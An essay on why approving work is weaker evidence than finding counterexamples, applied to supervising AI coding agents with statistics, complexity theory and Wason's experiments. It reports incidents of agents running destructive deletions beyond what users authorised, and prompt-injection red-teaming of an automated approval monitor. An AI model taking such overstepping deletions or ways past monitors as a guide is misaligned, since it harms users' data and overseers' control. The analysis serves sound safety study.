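# Why people confirm the absence of failure poorly, and whether they find counterexamples well

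## What separates approving something from looking for a case where it fails?

People review things they did not make to decide whether to rely on them, as when a radiologist reads a scan or a programmer checks a colleague's change before it goes into the product. The person requesting a review can ask the reviewer either to approve the thing if nothing in it is seriously wrong, or to find a case where it fails. According to a popular view, people are bad at confirming that nothing is wrong but good at finding what is. This now matters in practice for users of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for someone by running commands and editing files. Users have often supervised these agents by allowing or refusing one action after another. If the popular view is right, they might do better to look for failures.

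### One command, two reviewers

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy a script that builds a program, and the agent proposes to add this line:

```
rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR/"*
```

On Linux and macOS, `rm -rf` deletes files and folders without asking for confirmation. `$BUILD_DIR` stands for whatever folder the script has stored under that name, and the asterisk for the files and folders inside it. The line empties the build folder, which is normal for such a script.

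The developer shows the line to two colleagues. She asks one, the approver, whether it may go ahead, and tells the other, the hunter, to find a way it does harm.

To approve the line, a reviewer has to judge whether it will never delete anything that someone wanted to keep, whatever `BUILD_DIR` holds and whatever machine the script runs on. Someone looking for a failure needs only one case, such as an empty `BUILD_DIR`. The variable could be empty because an earlier step failed or someone misspelt the name, and the line would then be a command to delete everything from the top of the file system down.

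ShellCheck's *SC2115*, a documentation entry for a program that scans shell scripts for mistakes, describes the same pattern with a variable named `STEAMROOT`. That exact line was in the Linux version of Steam, a shop and launcher for video games. According to CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files*, the affected users had apparently moved their Steam folder or started the script with a reset option, and they could lose nearly all their own files, including photos. The operating system survived because users can delete only what they have permission to change.

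Agents write dangerous deletions too. Docker, a software company that offers tools for isolating agents, retells a Reddit user's account from December 2025. He had asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to clean up an old repository, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are routine project folders, but the last is the user's entire home directory. Such deletions can also affect a whole company. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an incident at a rental-management platform that led to a 30-hour outage.

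### The terms

A *counterexample* is one case that shows a general claim, such as "this never fails", to be false. The empty variable is a counterexample to the claim that the build line is safe. The approver has an *approval task*, in which she must say yes or no, and her yes implies that nothing in the item is seriously wrong. The hunter must instead produce a specific case that fails, which makes his task a *counterexample hunt*.

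The hunter shows the *witness*, the concrete evidence that lets someone else check the failure. For the build line, a witness is easy to produce. He empties the variable and puts the word `echo` in front of the command, so that the shell prints what it would have run. The output is a deletion command followed by the system's top-level folders, and the developer can repeat the experiment in a few seconds. Some tools have such a preview built in. The manual for Git, the version-control system, describes a dry-run option that lets its cleaning command run without removing anything.

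Some failures are harder to prove with an example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anyone can check which branches were on the list, but not whether the user meant those or only the copies on his own machine. The failure is a mismatch between what the agent did and what the user had authorised, and two honest people can disagree about that.

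A reviewer's verdict and the real state of the item combine in four ways:

| | Reviewer reports a failure | Reviewer reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **The item contains a failure** | Hit | Miss |
| **The item contains no failure** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The *base rate* is the share of reviewed items that contain a failure. When it is low, counting correct verdicts is nearly useless for judging how well a reviewer finds failures. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who approves every command is right 99.9% of the time but misses every harmful one.

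A reviewer who reports failures on weaker evidence will miss fewer real ones but raise more false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) sets out the standard model of this trade-off, signal detection theory. Its two main quantities are sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how far apart harmful and harmless items lie on the reviewer's scale of evidence, and the criterion is the point on that scale above which she reports a failure. Suppose the evidence for each kind of item follows a bell curve, and the two curves lie two standard deviations apart. A reviewer with her criterion halfway between them catches 84% of the harmful items and raises a false alarm on 16% of the harmless ones. If she moves her criterion up to the middle of the harmful curve, her sensitivity stays the same, but her false alarms fall to about 2% and she misses half the harmful items.

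Anthropic's figures for the automated check that can stand in for a human approver show the trade in a working system. A fast filter, with instructions to lean towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of the harmful ones. When a slower stage looked again at whatever the filter had stopped, Anthropic found that wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. (The miss rates rest on only 52 real harmful actions, so they are rough.)

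Asking a reviewer to find a failure may help her notice more, or it may only make her more willing to report problems. A study comparing such reviewers with those asked to approve the work can't separate these effects if it counts correct reports but not false alarms. Requiring reviewers to show a specific case that fails helps, because it exposes many false alarms.

The *detection probability* of a search is the chance that it finds a failure if one is there. A *seeded failure* is a known failure planted among the items under review to measure how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that could never run. A *red team* is a group of people or systems whose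 job is to make something fail before anyone relies on it. In the same programme of tests, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to see which would get past the automated check.

### Four differences

People who say that finding failures is easier than ruling them out may mean any of four things, which are not always all true.

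One difference is logical. Someone who approves the line claims that it does no serious harm in any case, while someone who reports a counterexample claims that it does serious harm in at least one. Each claim is the negation of the other, so anyone who knew whether one was true would also know whether the other was. But the two claims need very different evidence. A single case of serious harm proves that the line can fail, while a thousand safe runs don't prove that the next one will be safe.

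Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, built a philosophy of science on this asymmetry. A theory that has passed its tests has only temporary support, because a later test may overthrow it. He required a reproducible effect to refute a theory, since someone can always call a stray observation unreliable. Such an effect is close to what a witness provides.

A reviewer can get round the limit on proof by checking every case, if there are few, or by finding an argument that covers many at once. For example, ShellCheck recommends replacing the original with `"${BUILD_DIR:?}/"*`, which makes the command stop with an error whenever the variable is empty or missing. This follows from the rules of the shell, so nobody has to test it on many machines. The change prevents only that class of failure. If somebody sets `BUILD_DIR` to his home directory, the corrected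 line will still delete his documents.

The asymmetry is between the answers rather than the tasks, since either task can end with a failure found or none found. An approver may reject a line because of a single failing case, just as someone looking for failures would. Someone who looks for a failure and finds none has not shown that the line is safe, and if the developer then runs it because no failure was found, she is treating the search as an approval.

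Someone looking for a failure can stop at the first one, so the search is quick when failures are common or the searcher knows where to look. When there is nothing to find, the search has no natural stopping point and takes as long as a conscientious approver's check. A single counterexample is enough to settle the question, but it can be hard to find. If one setting in a thousand, such as an empty variable, makes a command fail, someone who tries settings at random will need a thousand attempts on average. Someone who has seen an empty variable cause a failure before will need one. The effort therefore depends heavily on what the searcher already knows, and also on whether the failure is visible in the item itself. A reader can see the stray `~/` on the line but can't tell from it who owns a branch on a shared server.

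If a search finds a counterexample, the developer can check it herself, and it doesn't matter whether the searcher was skilled or lucky. But how much she can conclude from an empty search depends on how likely it was to find a failure if one existed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none elsewhere. A bare approval is even harder to interpret, because it looks the same whether the approver studied the work for an hour or clicked without thinking. Planting known failures and counting how many the approver catches is one way to measure how reliable the approval is, though only for failures that resemble the planted ones.

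The fourth difference is psychological, so it applies only to people, whereas the others would hold for any reviewer, human or machine. What people do by habit may differ from what they can do when asked. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) distinguishes a *positive test*, which tries a case that should fit one's hypothesis, from a *negative test*, which tries a case that should not. If an astronomer's hypothesis is that stars of a certain kind, and only those, have planets, pointing her telescope at a star of that kind is a positive test, and pointing it at some other star is a negative test. People strongly favor positive tests, a habit that Peter Wason's experiments made famous as "confirmation bias". Klayman and Ha think the label is misleading because a positive test can also refute the hypothesis, as when the star turns out to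 have no planets. In their account, people default to positive testing when they lack specific information or have too much to keep in mind, and can go beyond it under better conditions.

The claim that the build line never does harm covers every case, so every trial of it is a positive test, and the approver cannot follow advice to make more negative tests. Whether she finds a failure depends on which cases she picks. If she runs the script with the build folder in its usual place, she will see it work, and repeating the run may never reveal a failure. The hunter who suspects the empty variable and tries it is also making a positive test, but of a different hypothesis, that the line fails in this case. Asking for failures may leave people's testing habits unchanged and only direct them to more useful cases, but this is a conjecture that needs experiments to support it.

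Plausible-looking code can mislead an approver, as habit can. Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that a reviewer can often catch a human programmer's mistake by thinking differently from the programmer, whereas code from a language model tends to look plausible even when it is faulty. If he is right, a line that looks normal is less likely to be correct than it used to be, although someone looking for a failing case has to read the same plausible code.

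### Two claims in one

The popular premise combines two claims. The first is that people are bad at confirming that a failure is absent, so their assurance that nothing is wrong deserves little weight. The second is that people are good at finding counterexamples.

The claim that people confirm the absence of failure poorly is more secure than the claim that they find counterexamples well. Part of the first claim is a matter of logic, since even a flawless reasoner needs some further argument to get from a run of safe cases to "never". The second is an empirical claim about human performance with no such logical support, and much of its appeal seems to come from confusing "one case is enough" with "one case is easy to find". Recognising a counterexample is a different skill from coming up with one, as the Steam script illustrates. Once somebody mentions the empty variable, anyone who knows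 the shell can see the problem, yet the line reached the public.

"Well" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people looking for failures find most of them, or only that they find more than people asked to approve would. A reviewer who catches three failures in ten is a poor safeguard by most standards. But if she would have caught only one in ten when asked to approve, looking for failures is still the better use of her time, provided it doesn't take far longer or produce so many false alarms that the real failures get overlooked. The comparison is more useful to anyone deciding how to supervise an AI agent, and the cleanest way to make it is to give similar reviewers the same items under both instructions.

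## Why is the absence of failure harder to establish than its presence?

Part of the difficulty of showing that something never fails comes from the task itself, so machines face that part as much as people do.

### What a clean run of trials shows

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of the situations it meets, and a tester tries it in n of them, which she picks at random. Each trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The tester can work out how high p would have to be for a run like hers to happen only one time in twenty:

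(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a particular complication can rule out complication rates above about 3%. If the complication is death, the record is still consistent with almost 3 deaths per 100 operations.

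Under the same rule, it takes 300 trials without a failure to bound the failure rate at 1%, and 3,000 to bound it at 0.1%. A failure that occurs once in a thousand trials takes 1,000 trials on average to find, so ruling out a failure at any given rate takes only about three times as many trials as finding one. But a run without failures only lowers the bound, and can never rule out failures rarer than that.

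Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to the lists of harmful requests that developers use to test language models. One well-known list, AdvBench, has 520 requests. A model that responds harmfully to one request in a thousand would still have a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses to all 520.

The bound is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that chance depends on how plausible high rates were before the test. 3/n also isn't an estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper bounds in later calculations to be cautious may backfire. For instance, if a company used the upper bound to budget for each kind of accident it had never seen, it would spend the most on whatever it had tested least.

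### Zero successes in 720 attacks

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a clean run of this kind. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, attacked coding agents with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages and other material an agent reads. With Claude Code's automated check switched on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.4%. But a model that detects a trick once will probably detect it again, so ten runs of one scenario are weaker evidence than ten different scenarios. In the extreme case, where the ten runs always come out alike, the effective sample size is 72 and the bound is about 4%.

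For cases in between, Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 720 attempts to an effective 379 and put the bound at 0.8%. This is an approximation, and ρ can't be estimated from this test because all 720 outcomes were the same. The same problem arises with human attackers. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert as a single trial when the expert adapts each message to the model's previous answer.

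Whichever bound is used, it covers only attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. Those attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker can tune an attack to the model he is facing. They were also weak against the newer models even without the automated check, succeeding 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would produce no successes about half the time, so the zero is very little evidence of how much protection the check adds. The attacks could work, though, since 5.83% of them succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a rival agent, Codex, with its own automated review running.

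Within three weeks, Willison (2026) relayed a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger of a different kind of attack on Claude Code's automated check. Rehberger said the attack worked 80% of the time. This didn't make the 0.4% or the 4% wrong, because his attack didn't come from the pool that Trajectory Labs had sampled. Kaur points out that a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test inputs to the real ones. The failures may all come from kinds of input that the test hardly covers.

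### What an approval is worth

Reviewers often judge one item at a time, and whoever asked for the review wants to know how likely that item is to contain a flaw when the reviewer finds none. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 such items have a flaw, a prior chance of 10%. A reviewer with a detection probability of 0.8 finds 80 of the 100 flawed items. She passes the other 20 and the 900 sound items, so 20 of the 920 items she passes, or 2.2%, are flawed.

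With a detection probability of 0.14 she would find 14 and pass 86, and the chance of a flaw in an item she had passed would be 86 in 986, or 8.7%. Her approval would have moved the figure by little more than one percentage point. (The 0.14 is not far-fetched: it is roughly the rate at which the paid testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment caught the dangerous command.)

In general, if the prior chance is π and the detection probability is d, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that remains after an empty search as

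π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

| Detection probability | Remaining chance of a flaw, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.14 | 8.7% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 2.2% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1% |

An approval is therefore only as informative as the search behind it. If someone clicks "yes" without reading, the chance that there is a flaw stays the same, however senior that person is. Adding approvers helps less than one might hope. It would take eleven reviewers, each with a 0.14 probability of detecting a flaw, to match one with a probability of 0.8. That assumes that their misses are independent, but a reviewer is rather likely to miss a flaw that the previous one missed.

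The formula also assumes that the reviewer never objects to a sound item. If she objects to a fraction f of sound items, her approval multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − d)/(1 − f). A reviewer who rejects 14% of everything at random catches 14% of the flaws, but her approvals leave the odds unchanged because the ratio is 1. Kaur makes the same point with invented figures for two red teams that have the same success rate, which is the figure red teams usually advertise. Both break 90% of unsafe systems, but the first also breaks 10% of acceptable ones and the second breaks 85%. If the first team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, compared with a fall of only a third if the second team fails.

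A counterexample with a witness needs none of this discounting when the question is whether the thing can fail at all, but it can lose that advantage when the question is how often it fails. Kaur uses 520 requests to test whether a model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1% or 0.5%. A clean record is about fourteen times as likely under the lower rate, which makes it strong evidence for that rate. But a single harmful answer also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about seven, because a model with a 1% rate should have produced about five. So a clean record can be strong evidence if the failures in question are common enough that the test should have found some. The same 520 requests are nearly useless for detecting failures that occur once in ten thousand requests.

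### Short evidence for yes, long evidence for no

A reviewer can reason about all the cases at once instead of relying on trials. The asymmetry is then in the length of the evidence, which can be short if a failure exists but may have to be enormous if none does.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, has names for the two situations. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, or witness, meaning a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Does any input of up to 1,000 characters crash this program within a million steps?" is one such question. If the answer is yes, an input that causes the crash is the certificate, and a computer can check it by running the program once.

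*coNP* is the class of questions for which every "no" has a short certificate. For the crash question, that would be a short demonstration that no input crashes the program. Some programs have one, just as a single rule of the shell showed that the corrected build line can't run with an empty variable. But nobody has a method that yields a short demonstration for every program, and most complexity theorists think none exists because they think NP and coNP are different classes. They haven't proved that the classes differ. A proof would also settle the more famous open question of P versus NP, since NP and coNP would be the same if P equalled NP. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, puts that question informally as whether "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable".

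The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem illustrates how lopsided the evidence can get. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem asks whether all the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible up to 7,825.

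A valid colouring is a list of 7,824 colours. It fits into less than a kilobyte, and a computer can check it in a second. The proof that no valid colouring exists for 7,825 numbers takes up almost 200 terabytes. A program produced it by dividing the problem into a million parts and showing that none had a solution, which took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores. Heule and colleagues compressed the result into a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild the proof. Rebuilding it takes another 13,000 processor hours, and checking it takes 16,000 more.

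Nobody knows whether the proof has to be this long. Heule and colleagues left open whether a human-readable version exists, but they found a partial explanation. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, and 625 and 7,800 share the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. This explanation is short, but it relies on a statement about every valid colouring, which is also a claim that there are no exceptions.

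The colouring wasn't easy to come by either. The best previous one had stopped at 7,664.

### What a proof covers

Checking every case can establish the absence of failure only when there are few enough cases to check. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer that tries a million per second can try them all in 72 minutes. If the function takes two such numbers, the same computer needs about 585,000 years.

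A proof has no such limit, but it establishes only the exact statement it proves. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a second team checked the triples result with a formally verified program, using 2,608 days of processor time. The result holds "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct", meaning that the formula must accurately express the colouring problem. The program that wrote the formula is 19 lines long, and Heule and colleagues suggest that a person can check such a program by hand, so the result still relies on human judgement at that step.

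For practical software, the corresponding document is the specification, which states what the program should do. Butler and Finelli (1993) write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification. A proof can't reveal that the specification left something out. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) add in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description. A mechanical engineer can allow for the difference with a safety margin, building a part to take more stress than it will meet. Software often has no comparable stress to leave a margin for, because its failures tend to come from odd combinations of events.

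Nobody seems to know how large the gap is in practice. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back after about twenty years, reported that the tools for formal proof had improved but that the field still wasn't collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Many of the things an AI agent does also have no specification to start from. For example, the agent that deleted branches on a shared server broke no formal rule.

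### Failures too rare to test for

When a proof isn't feasible, engineers go back to testing, but for the most dangerous equipment the rule of three requires an impractical amount of it. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini defend this figure as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and the system is only one of many on board. Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

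Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If testers run one copy, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and such equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider what an observer should believe after watching a system run without failing. If the observer had no prior opinion about the failure rate and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, they calculate that the probability it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify an even bet on the next thousand and not much beyond that. Someone who expects a million hours without failure after a thousand-hour test must have more or less believed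 that before the test began.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Between the 40th and 130th failures in the testing of one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, but the predicted mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054. The faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and the rest can cause failures very rarely. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

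Engineers have tried to avoid this problem by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But someone has to show that the failures are independent, and joint failures are as rare as failures of the whole system, so testing for them takes as long. The experiments that researchers could run gave discouraging results. In one, described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program and saw far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

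Computers have since made trials far easier to run. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that simulation could supply huge numbers of them. The doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful, and whether the program that marks each output right or wrong can be trusted. The same doubts apply to fuzzing, in which a machine feeds a program many generated inputs. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence at hand. That seems right, and it leaves room for progress. But in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini still told colleagues that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are very improbable are "so often wrong".

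### Estimating what a search has missed

Seeded failures can also be used to estimate how many real ones a reviewer has missed. Suppose a developer hides 20 failures in a program, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. Her detection probability for the seeded failures is 0.75. If the real ones are about as hard to find, her 30 are about three quarters of the total, so there were about 40 and about ten remain.

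Two searchers can make a similar estimate without planting anything, by comparing what they found. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose Ann finds 24 failures and Ben, working separately, finds 20, 12 of which are also on Ann's list. Ben found half of Ann's failures. If he also found half of all the failures, there are 40 in total. Between them they found 32, so about eight are left to find.

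Both estimates rely on an assumption that is usually too optimistic. Seeded failures may be easier to spot than real ones, because people can only plant failures they have thought of. The overlap method goes wrong if some failures are harder than others for everyone. Suppose there are 40 failures, 20 easy ones that each searcher finds with probability 0.9 and 20 hard ones that each finds with probability 0.1. On average Ann and Ben find 20 each, with about 16 in common. The overlap method then estimates a total of about 24, so they conclude that about one failure remains, when about 16 do. The method therefore makes two reviewers look most thorough when they share a blind spot, which is the same problem as with the three voting programs.

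The overlap between two searchers' findings doesn't help when neither finds anything, which is the usual outcome for a single command or a small change. Seeding still works in that case. If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 seeded failures and reports no real ones, the estimated detection probability is 0.8, and a 10% prior chance of a flaw falls to the 2.2% worked out above. But ten seeds give an imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the detection probability runs from 44% to 97%, so the remaining chance of a flaw could be anywhere from 0.3% to 6%.

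AI agents can fail in more ways than anyone can list, so it may be more useful to ask how likely the next session is to bring a kind of failure that nobody has seen. The classic Good–Turing estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 sessions produced 50 kinds of failure that occurred once each, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 5%. A developer who recalculates this after every session and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop because a lucky streak made the estimate too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often she checks it.

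Li and colleagues tried it by drawing at random from nearly 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures fell into 538 categories. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10% at 95% confidence. If no session had failed, 30 would have been enough, by the rule of three. Each session also needed a reliable label of failure or no failure. When they let a cheap but fallible automatic labeller do most of the labelling, they needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions.

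## Do people look for counterexamples when nobody asks them to?

The rule of three works for trials picked at random. But someone checking her own idea picks the trials herself, and if she picks only cases where the idea is bound to hold, she learns nothing from finding no failures. Psychologists have spent more than sixty years studying how people choose cases to test their ideas, beginning with a puzzle about three numbers.

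### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it. Each student repeatedly wrote down three numbers and a reason for choosing them, and Wason said each time whether the numbers followed the rule. He wanted the students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If a rule was wrong, he said so, and they could continue until 45 minutes were up.

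Wason's rule was "three numbers in increasing order". The example 2, 4, 6 suggests a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up in twos". Any numbers that go up in twos also increase, so a student who tries only examples of the narrower rule will get a yes every time and never learn that it is wrong.

One 19-year-old first-year student needed five announcements and 17 minutes:

| Numbers she tried | Did they follow the rule? | Rule she then announced |
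|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24, 1 3 5 | Yes, all of them | Start anywhere and add two each time (wrong) |
| 2 6 10, 1 50 99 | Yes, both | The middle number is the average of the other two (wrong) |
| 3 10 17, 0 3 6 | Yes, both | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount (wrong) |
| 12 8 4 | No | Keep adding the same number (wrong) |
| 1 4 9 | Yes | Any three numbers in order of size (right) |

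Her second, third and fourth rules are almost the same rule in new words. Wason noticed this in other students too, and it reminded him of people who blame a failed spell on its pronunciation. The numbers 1, 4, 9 were the first she tried that weren't evenly spaced, and they led her directly to the answer.

Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced anything. Wason compared the six with the 22 by counting how often a student's numbers agreed with a reason she had already given and how often they conflicted with one. The six averaged 1.79 conflicts for every agreement, and the 22 averaged 0.24. Fifteen of the 22 had no conflicts before they announced their rule. The 22 tried an average of 3.7 sets of numbers before announcing, compared with 8 for the six.

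Wason's ratio doesn't quite support his conclusion that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific. He counted a conflict whenever a student's numbers broke an earlier reason, whether she was trying to refute it or had simply moved on to another idea. The six students may just have tried more varied numbers, and six is a small group. But varied numbers could have been enough to find a counterexample. Three different numbers in a random order increase one time in six, so four sets picked at random have about an even chance of refuting "goes up in twos".

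The other 22 students can also be defended. Announcing a rule was an easy way to test it, since Wason would say whether it was right. Wason considered this explanation for the nine students who announced two or more wrong rules, but thought it unlikely because they could easily have tested a rule themselves. Thirteen students announced just one wrong rule, and ten of them got it right the next time (the other three made no further announcement). Many could therefore find the answer once they knew they had been wrong. But in more than half of all cases, the numbers a student tried right after hearing that a rule was wrong still fitted that rule. Wason also noted that in real life no authority tells people whether their inferences are right. An approver who misunderstands a command may discover the mistake only after the command has run.

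### The card people leave unturned

Wason's later puzzle, the selection task, gives people all the possible tests, whereas the 2-4-6 task requires them to invent their own. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) describes a version with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 2 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true or false.

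Only a card with a vowel and an odd number breaks the rule. The A and the 7 could each be such a card, so they are the right answer. The K doesn't matter because the rule covers only vowels. The 2 can't break the rule either, because a vowel on its back would fit the rule and a consonant would fall outside it.

In early experiments, 46% of people turned over the A and the 2, 33% turned over only the A, and 7% turned over the A, the 2 and the 7. Only 4% turned over the A and the 7.

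Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments from half a century of work on the puzzle. The table gives the percentages for people who made one of these four choices, with A, 2 and 7 standing for the equivalent cards in each experiment:

| Kind of rule | Experiments | A only | A and 2 | A, 2 and 7 | A and 7 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 104 | 36 | 39 | 5 | 19 |
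| Everyday, such as destinations and means of transport | 44 | 23 | 37 | 11 | 29 |
| Rules of conduct, such as a drinking age | 80 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 64 |

With abstract rules, three quarters of these people did not turn over the 7 card. People did much better with rules of conduct, but in those experiments they had to pick out the individuals who might be breaking the rule, for instance by drinking beer under age. That is close to being asked for counterexamples, so the better results don't show what people do unasked.

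Ragni and colleagues measured how closely the experiments agreed in ranking the four choices by popularity. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the abstract experiments scored 0.34, the everyday ones 0.25 and the rules of conduct 0.54. Ragni and colleagues call this a reasonable consensus, which seems too strong. Some of the disagreement doesn't affect the neglect of the 7, because "A only" and "A and 2" are so close in popularity that they can easily swap ranks, and both leave the 7 unturned. But the share of correct answers has also varied, from 4% in the early studies to 19% across the abstract experiments.

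Ragni and colleagues favour Johnson-Laird and Wason's 1970 explanation, in which people who don't think about falsification pick the cards that the rule mentions. People with partial insight may also pick the 7, and those with full insight pick only the cards that could break the rule. According to Khemlani's summary in *50 years of the selection task* (2018), the final version of the meta-analysis contrasts intuition, which yields examples of the rule, with deliberation, which yields potential counterexamples.

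If this explanation is right, people choose cards in combination. Ragni and colleagues tested this by simulating each experiment 10,000 times, selecting each card independently at the rate participants had chosen it. The real choices were more predictable than the simulated ones. In an experiment with 351 participants, for example, the real choices had an entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of 2.8 bits, while the simulated choices averaged 3.13 bits. None of the 10,000 simulations had an entropy as low as that of the real choices.

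That rules out theories in which people judge each card separately, but it doesn't prove the 1970 explanation. Critics whose abstract appears in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) object that the model built on that explanation "often fails to account for the data", and that the data can't determine the model's parameters.

### Positive tests that refute

Wason's students and the people who turned the 2 were both relying mainly on positive tests, that is, on cases that fitted the rule they had in mind. According to Klayman and Ha, whether such a test can refute a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. Take someone whose hypothesis is "goes up in twos":

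| The hypothesis is | Possible true rule | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Increasing numbers | Can't refute it | 2 4 7 gets a yes and refutes it |
| Too broad | Consecutive even numbers | 1 3 5 gets a no and refutes it | Can't refute it |
| Partly right | Three even numbers | 1 3 5 gets a no and refutes it | 4 6 2 gets a yes and refutes it |
| Entirely wrong | Decreasing numbers | Any positive test refutes it | 9 5 1 gets a yes and refutes it |
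| Exactly right | Goes up in twos | Can't refute it | Can't refute it |

(The "entirely wrong" case can't arise in Wason's task, because 2, 4, 6 fits both the hypothesis and the true rule.)

Wason deliberately designed his task so that the obvious hypotheses were too narrow, which is the only kind of wrong hypothesis that positive tests cannot expose. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) gave language models games of this kind, and the models that made more negative tests won more often.

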